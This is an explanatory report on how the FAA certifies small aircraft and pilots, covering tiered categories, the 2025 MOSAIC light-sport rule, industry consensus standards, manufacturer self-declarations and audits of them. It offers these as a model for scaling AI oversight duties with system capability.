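# Tiered certification and industry standards in US general aviation as a model for AI oversight

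## How the United States approves small aircraft and their pilots

NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, defines general aviation as all flying except military and scheduled airline flights. The official glossary definition, which the flight-training company Angle of Attack reproduces in *General Aviation*, also excludes unscheduled air carriers and commercial space operations. In the United States, general aviation consists mostly of small aircraft that people fly privately, for training or for recreation, but it also includes corporate jets and the helicopters that survey rush-hour traffic.

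Two federal agencies divide the safety work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, issues certificates and can suspend or revoke them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines its probable cause and recommends changes, according to the NTSB's *Who We Are and What We Do*. The board is independent of the FAA, but it cannot make rules, as Claiborne, in *What Is the NTSB?*, points out, so a recommendation has force only if someone else acts on it. Vapor lock, in which fuel boils in the lines and starves the engine, is a case in point. The NTSB made a safety recommendation about it, and the FAA now lists it among the subjects that makers of light aircraft should check with extra care, in its *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions*. (MOSAIC, short for Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification,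 is the FAA's 2025 revision of its rules for light-sport aircraft.)

### Design, factory, aircraft, pilot

The FAA can approve four different things, so the common phrase "FAA-approved airplane" is imprecise. Much of what follows depends on which of the four the agency approves.

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, and *How it Works* (FAA, 2026) describes how a manufacturer obtains one. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design has to meet, with special conditions or exemptions where the ordinary rules fit badly. The manufacturer drafts plans that state which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will demonstrate compliance with each regulation, and the FAA judges whether those methods are technically sound. FAA staff inspect the prototypes and oversee flight tests. The agency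 issues the certificate only after it has verified that the design meets every requirement.

A production certificate permits a company to build duplicates of an approved design. The FAA grants it after auditing the company's quality system. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, each new aircraft the holder builds qualifies for its own certificate "without further showing". A company with a type certificate but no production certificate can still build aircraft, but the FAA must inspect each one.

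Each aircraft is approved individually through an airworthiness certificate. The registered owner applies for the certificate, and it passes to the next owner with the aircraft. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Subpart H—Airworthiness Certificates*) distinguish standard certificates from special ones. Standard certificates go to aircraft with a type certificate in the main categories, from small private airplanes to airliners. Special certificates go to most other aircraft, including home-built and light-sport aircraft.

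Finally, the FAA certifies pilots, and its training and medical requirements increase with what the pilot wants to do. A pilot may be allowed to do less than the aircraft is approved to do. For example, a light-sport airplane may have four seats, but someone with a sport pilot certificate, which requires less training than a private pilot certificate, may carry only one passenger in it.

### The ladder of aircraft

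Not every aircraft needs all four approvals. The table is ordered from lightest to heaviest oversight. "Part" refers to a numbered part of the federal aviation regulations.

| Category | Example | What the FAA approves | Who vouches for the design | Whom it may carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralight | Aerolite 103 | Nothing | Nobody | The pilot alone |
| Amateur-built | Van's RV-7, built at home from a kit | Aircraft, pilot | The builder, informally | Passengers who do not pay |
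| Light-sport | Van's RV-12, built at the factory | Aircraft, pilot | The manufacturer, in a signed declaration | Up to four people in an airplane, two in other types, pilot included; no paying passengers |
| Small type-certificated (part 23) | Cirrus SR22 | Design, factory, aircraft, pilot | The FAA | Up to 19 passengers, who may pay |
| Airliner (part 25) | Boeing 787 | Design, factory, aircraft, pilot | The FAA | Paying passengers, in the hundreds |

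Ultralights are almost entirely exempt from this system. Under part 103, a powered ultralight must have a single occupant, be used only for sport or recreation, weigh less than 254 pounds empty and hold no more than five gallons of fuel. It may not exceed 55 knots (about 63 miles per hour) in level flight, and its stall speed, the slowest speed at which the wing still holds it up, may not exceed 24 knots. Within those limits, the aircraft needs no airworthiness certificate or registration, and the pilot needs no licence, medical certificate or experience and can be any age. In its advisory circular *AC 103-7*, the FAA reasons that anyone who chooses to fly an ultralight has weighed the dangers and "assumes personal responsibility". This argument depends on the single-seat rule, because it would not cover a passenger. It also doesn't cover people on the ground, so the limits on weight and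 speed have to protect them.

An amateur-built aircraft can carry a passenger, and the FAA does look at the aircraft itself. The builders must show that they made more than half of it themselves, for their own education or recreation. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft* asks them for a builder's log, a notarized statement and evidence that the aircraft complies with "acceptable aeronautical standards and practices". But no regulation sets design requirements for an amateur-built aircraft's materials, structural integrity or instruments, as the agency acknowledged in its 2023 proposal, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification*. The agency checks whether a kit leaves the buyer enough of the work, but according to its *Amateur-Built Aircraft Kits* it does not approve kits or their makers, even established companies.

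The FAA instead controls how the aircraft is used. A new amateur-built aircraft flies under tight operating limits until its owner shows in flight tests that it can fly safely, and then the limits are loosened. Unless the FAA specifically authorizes otherwise, the pilot must fly by day and in weather clear enough to navigate by sight. The pilot must also tell each person aboard that the aircraft is experimental, according to the rule as republished by CustomsMobile, a site that carries federal regulations.

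Light-sport aircraft are built entirely in a factory, but the FAA does not approve the design or the production line. Instead, the manufacturer declares in a signed statement of compliance that the aircraft meets standards the FAA has accepted, and the agency certifies each aircraft individually. Because of this added assurance, the owner may use it for more purposes, including flight training and some paid aerial work, but not for carrying passengers or cargo for hire. The first RV-12 to comply with the revised rules went to a Tennessee flight school in July 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *First MOSAIC-Compliant RV-12 Delivered at AirVenture*.

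Under part 23, the FAA judges the design itself. This part covers airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum takeoff weight of 19,000 pounds or less. The *Code of Federal Regulations* (2024) sorts them into four levels by number of passenger seats: up to one, two to six, seven to nine, and ten to 19. It also separates low-speed from high-speed airplanes at 250 knots. Larger airliners fall under part 25, which has detailed requirements ranging from structural integrity to flammability and emergency evacuation, according to the law firm Daeryun Law.

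The same aircraft model can be certified in two categories. The German company AutoGyro already held an FAA type certificate for its Cavalon gyroplane in the "primary" category, a class for simple personal aircraft. A gyroplane has a propeller that drives it forward and an unpowered overhead rotor that the passing air spins. On November 10, 2026, a Cavalon also received a light-sport certificate, which the company says was the first for any gyroplane under the revised rules (Ryan, 2026, *AutoGyro Secures First Gyroplane Certification Under MOSAIC*). The earlier light-sport rules had excluded gyroplanes. The FAA doesn't exempt type-certificate holders from the light-sport process, but it lets them reuse their earlier findings because type-certification standards are usually stricter. An aircraft's category therefore depends partly on which route its maker chooses, and is an imperfect guide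 to how dangerous the aircraft is.

### Rules that fix a method and rules that fix a result

The ladder settles how much proof the FAA wants. The form of the rules settles what a manufacturer has to prove.

A prescriptive rule fixes how someone must design or test a thing. For example, a town could require every bicycle to have two rim brakes with rubber pads at least five centimetres long. An inspector can enforce this with a ruler, but it forbids disc brakes, however good they are. A performance-based rule fixes the result and leaves the method open. The town could instead require that a rider travelling at 25 kilometres an hour be able to stop within six metres on a dry road. This allows disc brakes and any later design that meets the limit, but it is harder to enforce, because someone has to decide how heavy the test rider should be, what counts as dry, and how many stops make a fair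 trial.

The rules for light-sport aircraft have shifted partly from design limits to performance limits. Under the 2004 rules, a light-sport aircraft could weigh no more than 1,320 pounds, or 1,430 if it operated from water. According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, that limit hindered designs and equipment that would have made the aircraft safer. A designer who wanted a stronger cabin had to save the weight somewhere else. The revised rules drop the weight limit and, for airplanes, cap the stall speed at 61 knots with flaps extended. Stall speed directly affects how fast an airplane is moving when it lands or crashes. The text now in force, which CustomsMobile reproduces as *Eligibility*, still limits the number of seats and rules out pressurized cabins. Part 23 had already changed in a similar way in 2016, when a rewrite replaced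 many detailed design rules with safety objectives.

A performance-based rule states only the result an aircraft must achieve, so the manufacturer needs an FAA-accepted way to show that its design does so. The FAA calls this a means of compliance. For the bicycle, it would be the written test procedure, including the rider's weight and the number of stops.

In general aviation that procedure often comes from a consensus standard, a technical specification that a committee of manufacturers, users and officials agrees on within a standards body. The most important such body here is ASTM International, whose committee F37 handles light-sport aircraft. FAA staff take part in the committee's work, according to the agency's notice, quoted in Australian Flying's *FAA Administrator accepts MOSAIC standards* (2026). The agency then decides whether to accept the standard. In July 2026 the FAA accepted,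 with its own changes, four top-level ASTM standards, one each for airplanes, gliders, gyroplanes and powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and cruise on wings. Each refers to more detailed standards on particular functions. ASTM holds the copyright, so readers have to go to ASTM for the technical detail behind the federal rule.

A light-sport manufacturer must use consensus standards that the FAA has accepted or approved. Any standards body may offer such standards, but so far the FAA knows only of F37 doing so. Under part 23, a consensus standard is one of several ways to comply. The FAA accepted an ASTM standard for these airplanes in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), but an applicant may still propose a different method.

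A performance-based rule can also take effect before there is an accepted way to meet it. The revised light-sport rules create a designation for aircraft with "simplified flight controls". Such an aircraft must control its own flight path and prevent loss of control under likely circumstances, whatever the pilot does. The rule leaves the choice of sensors and software to the designer. But when the FAA accepted the new standards in July 2026, it had none that would let a manufacturer claim this designation for any of the four types of aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards*, so manufacturers had to wait for the committee.

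### The safety continuum

The FAA bases all of these tiers on a principle it calls the safety continuum, under which certification becomes stricter as the public's exposure to risk grows. Exposure depends on both the aircraft's capability and what people may do with it, so the agency can reduce risk by limiting either one. Amateur-built aircraft get little design scrutiny but face tight limits on their use, while type-certificated aircraft get closer design scrutiny and looser limits. The FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* rates exposure as "very low/low" for experimental aircraft, "low" for light-sport aircraft and "low/med" for small type-certificated ones. These ratings are the agency's judgments, given without figures.

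The continuum also creates incentives to move between categories. In its 2023 proposal, the FAA reasoned that a more capable light-sport category would attract owners who might otherwise choose an experimental aircraft, moving them to aircraft with higher design requirements. But a manufacturer that would once have sought a type certificate may instead sign its own declaration. The net effect on safety depends on how many move each way and how reliable the declarations are.

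Lawmakers and AI companies now face a similar design problem. They are mainly concerned with frontier models, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Several laws identify these models partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute resembles the old 1,320-pound limit in that a developer can calculate it before release, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished system can do. The question for AI is whether duties can instead scale with a system's actual capabilities, and who would write the standards and check that developers meet them.

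## Aircraft approved on the manufacturer's own declaration

The FAA created the light-sport category to fix a problem in the lowest tier of certification. In the early 2000s, many Americans flew small aircraft that were too heavy to count as ultralights, or had a second seat, and that fit no other category well. The FAA's *Certification of Aircraft and Airmen for the Operation of Light-Sport Aircraft* (2004) estimated that 15,000 people flew such aircraft without a pilot certificate. The new rule tightened oversight of this group by requiring them to get pilot certificates and giving them until January 31, 2008 to get experimental certificates for their aircraft. It also loosened oversight of manufacturers by letting them sell finished two-seat aircraft without a type certificate.

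### The 2004 limits

The FAA's first proposal, FAA (2002), described light-sport aircraft as small, simple and low in performance, and would have capped them at 1,232 pounds, a stall speed of 39 knots and a top speed of 115 knots. The final rule raised these limits to 1,320 pounds for land-based aircraft, a stall speed of 45 knots with the flaps retracted, and a top speed of 120 knots. It kept the restrictions to two seats, a single engine and, for most types, fixed landing gear. It still excluded helicopters because the agency considered them too complex.

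The FAA used its judgment to set the exact limits. Of more than 4,700 public comments, 489 concerned the weight limit. The FAA conceded that one could argue for a weight or speed "somewhat higher or lower", and wrote that only time and experience would show whether the provisions needed changing. The reasoning behind the limits was easier to defend than the figures. A design mistake in a light, slow, simple aircraft that carries at most one passenger can hurt few people, so the government can accept weaker proof that the design is sound.

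### From design to airworthiness certificate

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FAA acts at three points. It accepts the standards, audits manufacturers, and certifies individual aircraft after reviewing the manufacturer's declaration, while the manufacturer does everything in between.

A company first designs the aircraft and flies prototypes, usually on experimental certificates for research and development. Its staff test and analyse the design against every applicable consensus standard and keep the evidence. The company must tell the FAA about a new model six months or more ahead of the first delivery, so that the agency can schedule an audit. In its FAQ, the FAA says it conducts these audits "subject to resource availability", so a model can reach customers without one.

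The company then builds each aircraft under a quality assurance system that itself has to meet a consensus standard, and tests every finished aircraft on the ground and in the air. Only after that does it sign the statement of compliance. Each aircraft has its own statement, which identifies it by serial number and names the standards used. The rule that applied until July 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, required the manufacturer to declare that:

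- the aircraft meets the named standards and matches the company's design data;
- the aircraft passed its production tests and is in a condition for safe operation;
- the company will give any interested person the operating, maintenance and training documents;
- the company will monitor and correct safety problems after delivery;
- the company will give the FAA unrestricted access to its facilities on request.

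The revised form, which OMB.report reproduces, keeps the core of this declaration and adds statements about the new federal design requirements, paid aerial work and simplified flight controls.

Finally, the owner or the owner's agent applies for an airworthiness certificate, and an FAA inspector or a person the agency has designated examines the papers and the aircraft. The inspector must find the aircraft "in a condition for safe operation". For a new aircraft built under a type certificate alone, without a production certificate, the FAA must also find that it conforms to the approved design. A light-sport aircraft has no approved design to compare it with. An inspector can notice a loose control cable or a missing placard, but the FAA normally relies on the manufacturer's declaration for whether the wing held the required load in testing.

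Several rules are meant to ensure that whoever signs the declaration can answer for it. Only the company that both designs and produces the aircraft may sign, so an importer cannot. A foreign-built aircraft must come from a country whose airworthiness agreement with the United States covers airplanes, and it must also be eligible to fly in that country. The EU's agreement qualifies, but India's does not, even for a glider. The FAA treats such an agreement as a sign that the country can regulate complex aircraft, so for imports it relies partly on another government's competence. It also runs a hotline where anyone can report a declaration they believe is false, anonymously if they wish.

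### Duties after the sale

A manufacturer's duties continue for as long as its aircraft fly. It must run a system for collecting reports of safety problems and issue "safety directives" that tell owners how to fix them. If the FAA thinks a defect calls for mandatory action, it can ask the manufacturer for information and issue an airworthiness directive, which binds every owner.

Under the 2004 system, owners also had to obey the manufacturer's safety directives. The 2025 revision made these advisory, like manufacturers' service bulletins for type-certificated aircraft. A private company can therefore no longer compel a repair, which protects owners from unnecessary or self-serving orders. But the safety of the existing fleet now depends more on whether owners follow advice and how quickly the FAA issues its own directives.

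The manufacturer also keeps some control over what owners do to their aircraft. Under the old rule, an owner who altered a light-sport aircraft without authorization from the manufacturer, or from another person acceptable to the FAA, risked losing the airworthiness certificate. The revised rule requires this authorization only for major repairs and alterations.

### How the weight limit worked against safety

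The 2004 weight limit of 1,320 pounds left designers little room for safety equipment. Two 190-pound people and 20 gallons of gasoline, at about six pounds a gallon, weigh 500 pounds, which leaves 820 for the wings, cabin, engine and instruments. To add a 40-pound emergency parachute, the designer must take 40 pounds out of the structure, or the crew must carry almost seven gallons less fuel.

The results were visible in the aircraft that companies sold, which AVweb's *MOSAIC Expands Sport Pilot Privileges, LSA Criteria* describes as "smallish, sometimes flimsy" and hard to fit with new safety equipment. In its 2023 proposal, the FAA said more weight would allow airframes that withstand the hard landings of flight training, cabins that fit larger people, more fuel, and better handling in gusts and crosswinds. Handling matters because wind close to the ground easily throws a very light airplane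 about.

The FAA had already granted eleven exemptions for heavier aircraft, the largest allowing up to 1,850 pounds, or 40 percent over the limit. Each time, it accepted that the extra weight would allow safety improvements it had not considered when it wrote the 2004 rule. These findings rest on engineering arguments, and the FAA's proposal gives no separate accident rate for the exempted aircraft. Still, eleven exemptions from the same weight limit are good evidence that the limit was too low, and they gave an advantage to companies with the time and money to petition.

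### What the 2025 rule changed

The FAA published the MOSAIC rule on July 24, 2025. Most changes for pilots and mechanics took effect that October, and the changes to aircraft certification followed on July 24, 2026.

The revised rule abolishes the weight limit, allows airplanes up to four seats and raises the top speed from 120 to 250 knots. Manufacturers may use electric motors, more than one engine, retractable landing gear and propellers that the pilot can adjust in flight. The rule also makes helicopters and powered-lift aircraft eligible for the first time.

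Light-sport aircraft may also do more paid work. Under the 2004 rule, owners could charge for flight instruction and towing. They may now charge for other aerial work, which the FAA broadly understands as paid work from the air that does not involve carrying people or property. The manufacturer decides which jobs an aircraft may do, tests it for them and lists them in the statement of compliance.

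In exchange, the FAA imposed new duties. The 2004 system had no federal design requirements for these aircraft, so the industry standards were the only technical rules. The new part 22 of the regulations sets federal requirements on subjects such as structural integrity, fire protection and emergency evacuation, and manufacturers now use the industry standards to comply with them. The FAA can therefore judge a standard against its own requirements.

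Under Part 22, employees who decide whether an aircraft complies must also be trained to assess compliance, and whoever signs the declaration must be trained and certified in the requirements for issuing it. The FAA added these requirements after a 2010 review found that most of the manufacturers it visited could not fully support their declarations. The requirements should reduce honest mistakes, but they do not add an independent check, because the manufacturer certifies its own signatories and the training follows a standard written by the industry committee.

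### Stall speed as a measure of crash energy

With the weight limit removed, the 61-knot limit on stall speed became the main restriction on an airplane. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies this limit in the landing configuration, at the aircraft's maximum takeoff weight and with the load in the least favourable position. The FAA had proposed 54 knots in 2023 and raised the limit in the final rule.

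Stall speed reflects weight without fixing it. At the stall, a wing produces the most lift it can, and that lift just equals the aircraft's weight:

W = ½ρv²SC

Here W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, v the stall speed, S the wing area and C the wing's maximum lift coefficient, which flaps increase. Solving for speed gives v = √(2W/ρSC), so if the wing stays the same, stall speed grows with the square root of weight. An airplane that stalls at 45 knots when it weighs 1,320 pounds would stall at about 53 knots at 1,850 pounds. The changes the FAA had allowed by exemption included a stall speed of 54 knots. A designer working under a stall-speed limit can therefore add a stronger cabin, but may need a larger wing or better flaps to stay within the limit.

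The limit bears on safety because a pilot who has to land in a field cannot fly slower than the stall speed and stay in control. It is roughly the lowest speed at which a controlled crash can happen. The energy that the crash must absorb is ½mv², where m is the aircraft's mass, so energy grows with the square of speed:

| | 45 knots | 61 knots | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 23.2 | 31.4 | 36% |
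| Energy per kilogram, in joules | 268 | 492 | 84% |
| Average deceleration if the aircraft stops within 3 metres | 9 g | 17 g | 84% |

The last row shows the energy as force on the body, in multiples of gravity. Real crashes don't slow an aircraft evenly, so peak forces would be higher. The table also understates how far the FAA moved the limit, because the old 45-knot limit applied with flaps retracted, and an airplane that just met it could land more slowly with flaps extended.

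Energy per kilogram matters most to the people in the aircraft, but people on the ground are exposed to the total energy, which also depends on mass. A 1,320-pound airplane at 45 knots carries about 160 kilojoules, while a hypothetical 3,000-pound four-seater at 61 knots would carry about 670, more than four times as much. The new rule limits total energy only indirectly. The FAA's *MOSAIC Pilot Certification Briefing* explains that the separate stall limit for airplanes that sport pilots may fly, 59 knots with flaps retracted, is meant to control weight and cruise speed indirectly.

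Stall speed also indicates crash energy only in the mildest case. An airplane that hits a hillside at cruising speed carries far more energy, and at the new 250-knot maximum it carries more than four times as much per kilogram as at the old 120-knot maximum. A low stall speed also doesn't prevent engine fires or structural failure. The rule sets no stall limit for rotorcraft or powered-lift aircraft, for which a wing's stall speed would be a poor guide.

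Stall speed is a better proxy than weight because it describes what the finished aircraft does instead of what went into it. Measuring it requires an agreed test, since stall speed changes with loading and flap setting. An AI law that measured capability instead of training compute would also need an agreed test.

### The standards accepted in July 2026

A manufacturer could not use the new category until the FAA accepted standards for it. Its acceptance took effect on July 16, 2026, eight days before the certification rules did. AVweb reported that the acceptance covered the four top-level ASTM standards, for airplanes (F3815-26a), gliders (F3836-26), gyroplanes (F3841-26) and powered-lift aircraft (F3840-26).

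The FAA's *Part 22 Subpart B Accepted MOC for Light-Sport Category Gyroplane* lists 36 more detailed documents supporting the gyroplane standard alone and matches them to each section of the federal rule. For fire protection, a gyroplane manufacturer has to consult six of them, on subjects from fuel and batteries to occupant safety.

The same document shows what the FAA did with the committee's work. The FAA put back a landing-gear standard that ASTM had accidentally left out of the list for structural integrity. ASTM had also accidentally made its standard on compliance audits mandatory for gyroplanes and powered-lift aircraft, and the FAA made it optional for all four types. The agency made no finding on the suitability of a guide to computer-based control systems that ASTM had listed under quality assurance. The document shows that FAA staff checked the package closely enough to catch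 errors in its cross-references, but not how thoroughly they examined the engineering.

The public could formally comment only after the acceptance had taken effect, and Kitplanes (2026) reported that comments were open until August 17. People outside the FAA had taken part earlier through the ASTM committee, but that route suits manufacturers and pilots' associations better than people who live beside an airfield.

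Several kinds of aircraft still had no accepted standard in July 2026. The Experimental Aircraft Association's notice *FAA Accepts ASTM Standards for New Part 22 Aircraft* lists helicopters, powered parachutes and weight-shift-control aircraft, which the pilot steers by shifting their weight relative to the wing. The notice counts multicopters, which fly on several rotors like a large drone, among the accepted types. But AVweb and Kitplanes report that the FAA accepted F3840-26 only for powered-lift aircraft, although ASTM wrote it for multicopters too. No type had an accepted standard for simplified flight controls.

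The gap only delayed a new opportunity for helicopters, but powered parachutes and weight-shift aircraft had been in the category since 2004, and American owners had registered nearly 800 of them by January 2023. The old standards no longer support certificates for new factory-built aircraft delivered after July 24, 2026, so on the face of the rule, manufacturers of powered parachutes and weight-shift aircraft lost an existing route to market until the committee finished its work. Aircraft already certified were unaffected. When a regulator relies on a committee for its means of compliance, the order in which the committee does its work can determine which manufacturers are able to sell.

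### Duties and privileges compared

The table places the old and new light-sport rules between those for the two neighbouring categories. It draws mainly on the FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View*.

| | Amateur-built | Light-sport, 2004 rule | Light-sport, since July 2026 | Small type-certificated (part 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal design requirements | None | None; industry standards only | Part 22 | Part 23 |
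| Who finds that the design complies | Nobody | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's trained staff | FAA |
| Control of production | None | Manufacturer's quality system | Manufacturer's quality system, under part 22 | FAA production certificate, or FAA inspection of each aircraft |
| Main limits on airplanes | None on size or speed | 1,320 pounds, 2 seats, 45-knot stall (flaps retracted), 120 knots | 4 seats, 61-knot stall (flaps extended), 250 knots | 19,000 pounds, 19 passenger seats |
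| Safety fixes the owner must make | FAA directives on type-certificated engines and propellers | FAA and manufacturer directives | FAA directives | FAA directives |
| Flights over densely populated areas | Only with FAA permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid flight training | Only with FAA permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other paid aerial work | No | Towing only | Yes, if the manufacturer has tested and listed it | Yes |
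| Passengers or cargo for hire | No | No | No | Yes |

Light-sport airplanes can now carry twice as many people as before at about twice the speed. This brings what they may do much closer to what part 23 allows, but the manufacturer still makes the finding of compliance. The main privilege the FAA still withholds is carrying passengers for hire, which keeps these airplanes from being used to fly ticket buyers who have no way to judge the aircraft. Despite these changes, the FAA's summary rates the public's exposure to risk as "low" under both the 2004 and the revised rules. The agency defends the expansion by pointing to the category's accident record, which comes almost entirely from aircraft built to the older, tighter limits.

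## What audits and case reports found about industry standards

An aircraft can be unsafe even if its manufacturer has declared it compliant, either because it does not meet the standard or because the standard leaves out something important. Investigators found both problems in light-sport aircraft in 2009 and 2010. Ten years later, congressional auditors found that FAA engineers, who still judge the designs of small type-certificated airplanes, were unsure how to use industry standards to do so.

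### How a committee writes a standard

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use industry standards when practicable, according to ASTM International's *LSA Case Study*. The White House budget office applies the act through a policy called Circular A-119. Under the circular, a standards body should be open to anyone with an interest, balance those interests, follow due process and hear appeals. Its members need to reach general agreement but don't have to be unanimous.

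ASTM's committee F44, the counterpart to its light-sport committee, F37, writes standards for airplanes certified under part 23. *F44 General Aviation Aircraft Regulatory Briefings* (Genster, 2021) lists F44's subcommittees, which include one each for flight, structures and liaison with regulators. A subcommittee drafts a standard, and members vote on it by ballot. Anyone who votes against it must explain the objection in writing, and the committee must consider that objection before the standard can go ahead. A single member cannot block a standard if most other members find the objection unpersuasive.

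In a 2013 notice, the FAA explained that it helps develop light-sport standards as a member of F37 instead of through rulemaking. It invites public comments on the standards it accepts, but it received none on the set it had accepted the year before. Perhaps nobody objected, but ASTM also charges for copies, which makes it harder for outsiders to comment.

Whether officials can vote on a standard affects how early the committee hears their objections. An industry group whose recommendations appear in Genster's briefing urged regulators' lawyers to let technical specialists vote on standards, "especially allowing negative votes". The group argued that committees need to know when a regulator will reject a standard, and why. The request suggests that some officials could not vote no at the time. Such officials can object in discussion, but the committee gets the agency's firm answer only after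 it has finished its work.

### What the FAA changes before it accepts a standard

In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), the FAA accepted 63 means of compliance based on 30 standards from F44. It accepted 46 as published and changed the other 17.

The FAA also found gaps in the standards, such as the lack of a provision for a runaway trim motor, which can pitch the airplane up or down without a command from the pilot. Applicants whose airplanes had powered trim needed to add their own requirement, and the FAA suggested using one from the detailed rules it had just replaced.

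In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2022), the FAA declined to give general acceptance to a standard for electric propulsion, a new technology, "due to inexperience with the standard". Manufacturers could still propose it for individual projects, where FAA engineers would see how it worked on a real airplane.

The latest list took effect on November 18, 2026. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) leaves many standards unchanged but includes these edits:

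| Subject | FAA's change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical load analysis | Replaces "should" with "must" throughout | Recommendations become requirements |
| Aircraft systems | Rejects the committee's tables of which airplanes each requirement covers | The FAA decides which airplanes each requirement covers |
| Lightning | Substitutes its own text for the committee's | Functions needed for safe flight must continue during and after a strike |
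| Stalls | Requires single-engine airplanes not certified for aerobatics to demonstrate enhanced low-speed behaviour | Addresses loss of control near the ground |
| Simplified load calculations | Limits them to low-speed airplanes with no more than six passenger seats | Larger and faster airplanes need the full calculation |

The FAA had previously accepted the same edition of the electrical standard, including its "should," without changes in both 2022 and 2025. By contrast, it made essentially the same substitution in the lightning text in 2022, 2025 and 2026, for three successive editions of the standard. The FAA can therefore impose its wording without winning a committee vote, but the committee doesn't have to adopt that wording in the next edition.

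The FAA has to repeat this work often. ASTM's policy calls for a committee to review each standard within five years of its last approval, and the FAA must separately accept any technical revision. Andy Supinie of the FAA told F44 in 2021 that standards change relatively fast and that regulators tend to fall behind in reviewing them. Manufacturers also need time to adjust. When the FAA accepted revised light-sport standards in October 2018, it let manufacturers use either the old or the new editions for a year (FAA, 2022).

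### Unsure staff and unmeasured effects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how FAA staff were using the 2016 rewrite of part 23, known as Amendment 64. For its 2020 report, *Aviation Certification*, GAO auditors read FAA documents and interviewed staff in the four of the agency's eight certification offices that had handled most of the projects under the new rules. They also interviewed manufacturers and others in the industry.

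FAA staff told GAO that they did not know how much detail to require from applicants. An applicant might cite an ASTM standard as its means of compliance, but the standards did not always match the federal rules one-to-one. Staff were unsure whether the applicant also had to say which parts of the standard it was using. Staff described their training as too general, and some said the lack of guidance had caused delays and possibly inconsistent decisions.

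The headquarters branch that was supposed to keep decisions consistent could not track all of the projects under the new rules. It estimated that changes to existing designs made up more than half of that work, but the FAA's notification system did not record which version of the rules those projects used. Branch officials assumed that staff or applicants would contact them if problems arose.

The FAA also had no measures of whether the new rules were achieving their aims, and no plan to develop any. GAO made seven recommendations, and the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, agreed with all of them. In July 2024, GAO's public record showed four as met and three as open:

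| Recommendation | Status | What the FAA had done |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the resources needed | Open | Appointed an executive and created a branch for consensus standards |
| Help staff link standards to rules | Met | Published a table matching each rule to its standards |
| Set procedures for reviewing applicants' methods | Met | Issued a guide and named the managers who approve methods |
| Clarify when staff need an "issue paper" and how to record concerns without one | Open | Was testing new guidance |
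| Collect and share staff feedback | Met | Introduced a feedback form and held meetings |
| Track projects under the new rules | Met | Added a field to its notification system |
| Measure effects on safety, cost, innovation and technology adoption | Open | Counted standards, participation in committees and acceptance times |

The last row matters most for judging the policy. The FAA's counts measure activity in the standards process, and they could all rise while accidents, costs and the adoption of safety equipment stayed the same.

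Issue papers, the subject of an open recommendation, are formal records of significant questions in a certification project. GAO wanted staff to have a clear way to document their concerns and get them resolved. The industry group in Genster's briefing, by contrast, wanted regulators to rely less on issue papers when an applicant proposes its own method, and to settle such matters early in the ordinary course of a project. Fewer papers would save time, but would leave less of a record when an engineer is overruled.

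GAO relied mainly on interviews from the first three years of a new system, when some confusion was likely. Industry reported similar trouble with training and with the level of detail required, so the complaints did not come only from staff who disliked the change. GAO did not report any approvals of unsafe designs.

### Declarations that manufacturers could not support

Light-sport aircraft never go through that kind of design review, so the FAA sent a team to check whether manufacturers' declarations were reliable. Between September 2008 and March 2009, the team visited 30 US facilities, covering 14 manufacturers and 16 distributors. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Assessment Report* (2010) reproduces the executive summary of the results.

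The team surveyed and interviewed companies on site and examined how they applied the regulations and standards. It concluded that most facilities could not fully demonstrate that they could comply with certain standards. Some manufacturers lacked ordinary quality controls, and many had no system for correcting recurring faults. Distributors that assembled and inspected aircraft seldom used the manufacturer's procedures or records. The team also found that the people the FAA had designated to inspect light-sport aircraft did not know the rules and standards well enough, which weakened the only outside check every aircraft gets.

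In its *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft* (2012), the FAA described American companies that assembled imported aircraft and signed the manufacturer's declarations as if they had designed and built them. Other aircraft came from countries without the required airworthiness agreement and passed through a country that had one, where someone else signed the declarations. In both cases, the signers did not or could not do what they promised in the declarations.

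Most light-sport aircraft may still have met the standards, since a company could have tested a wing properly but kept poor records. AOPA's *FAA gives light sport industry a progress report* says that when the team briefed the industry in January 2009, partway through its work, it had found mainly paperwork problems and reported no safety problems. But a declaration is useful only if someone can check it, and without records neither the FAA nor a buyer could tell a sound aircraft from an unsound one.

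The team reported 93 percent confidence that its results represented the whole industry. That figure is hard to interpret because the executive summary doesn't give a margin of error or describe how the team chose the facilities. The finding is good evidence that the problem was widespread in 2009, but not a precise estimate of its extent.

### Regular audits with unpublished results

The assessment team recommended that the FAA reconsider relying solely on manufacturers' declarations. In 2012 the agency agreed that the process needed more FAA involvement than it had first planned. It warned that if it found a declaration inaccurate, it would refuse an airworthiness certificate until the manufacturer showed that the aircraft met the standards. It also would not treat a company as a manufacturer unless the company could support what it had signed. Kitplanes' *Editor's Log* noted that some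 existing fleets could therefore lose their light-sport status and have to fly as experimental aircraft.

Regular audits began under an order that the FAA issued in 2013. The current version, the FAA's *Special Light-Sport Aircraft Audit Program* (2025), sets out how they work:

1. The FAA plans audits by fiscal year, using information such as which manufacturers and models are new. It gives at least 30 days' notice, but it can order an immediate audit after an accident or a tip from the industry.
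2. Auditors check the company against federal rules, the accepted standards and its own procedures. They should not audit a facility whose aircraft they, or inspectors they supervise, have certified.
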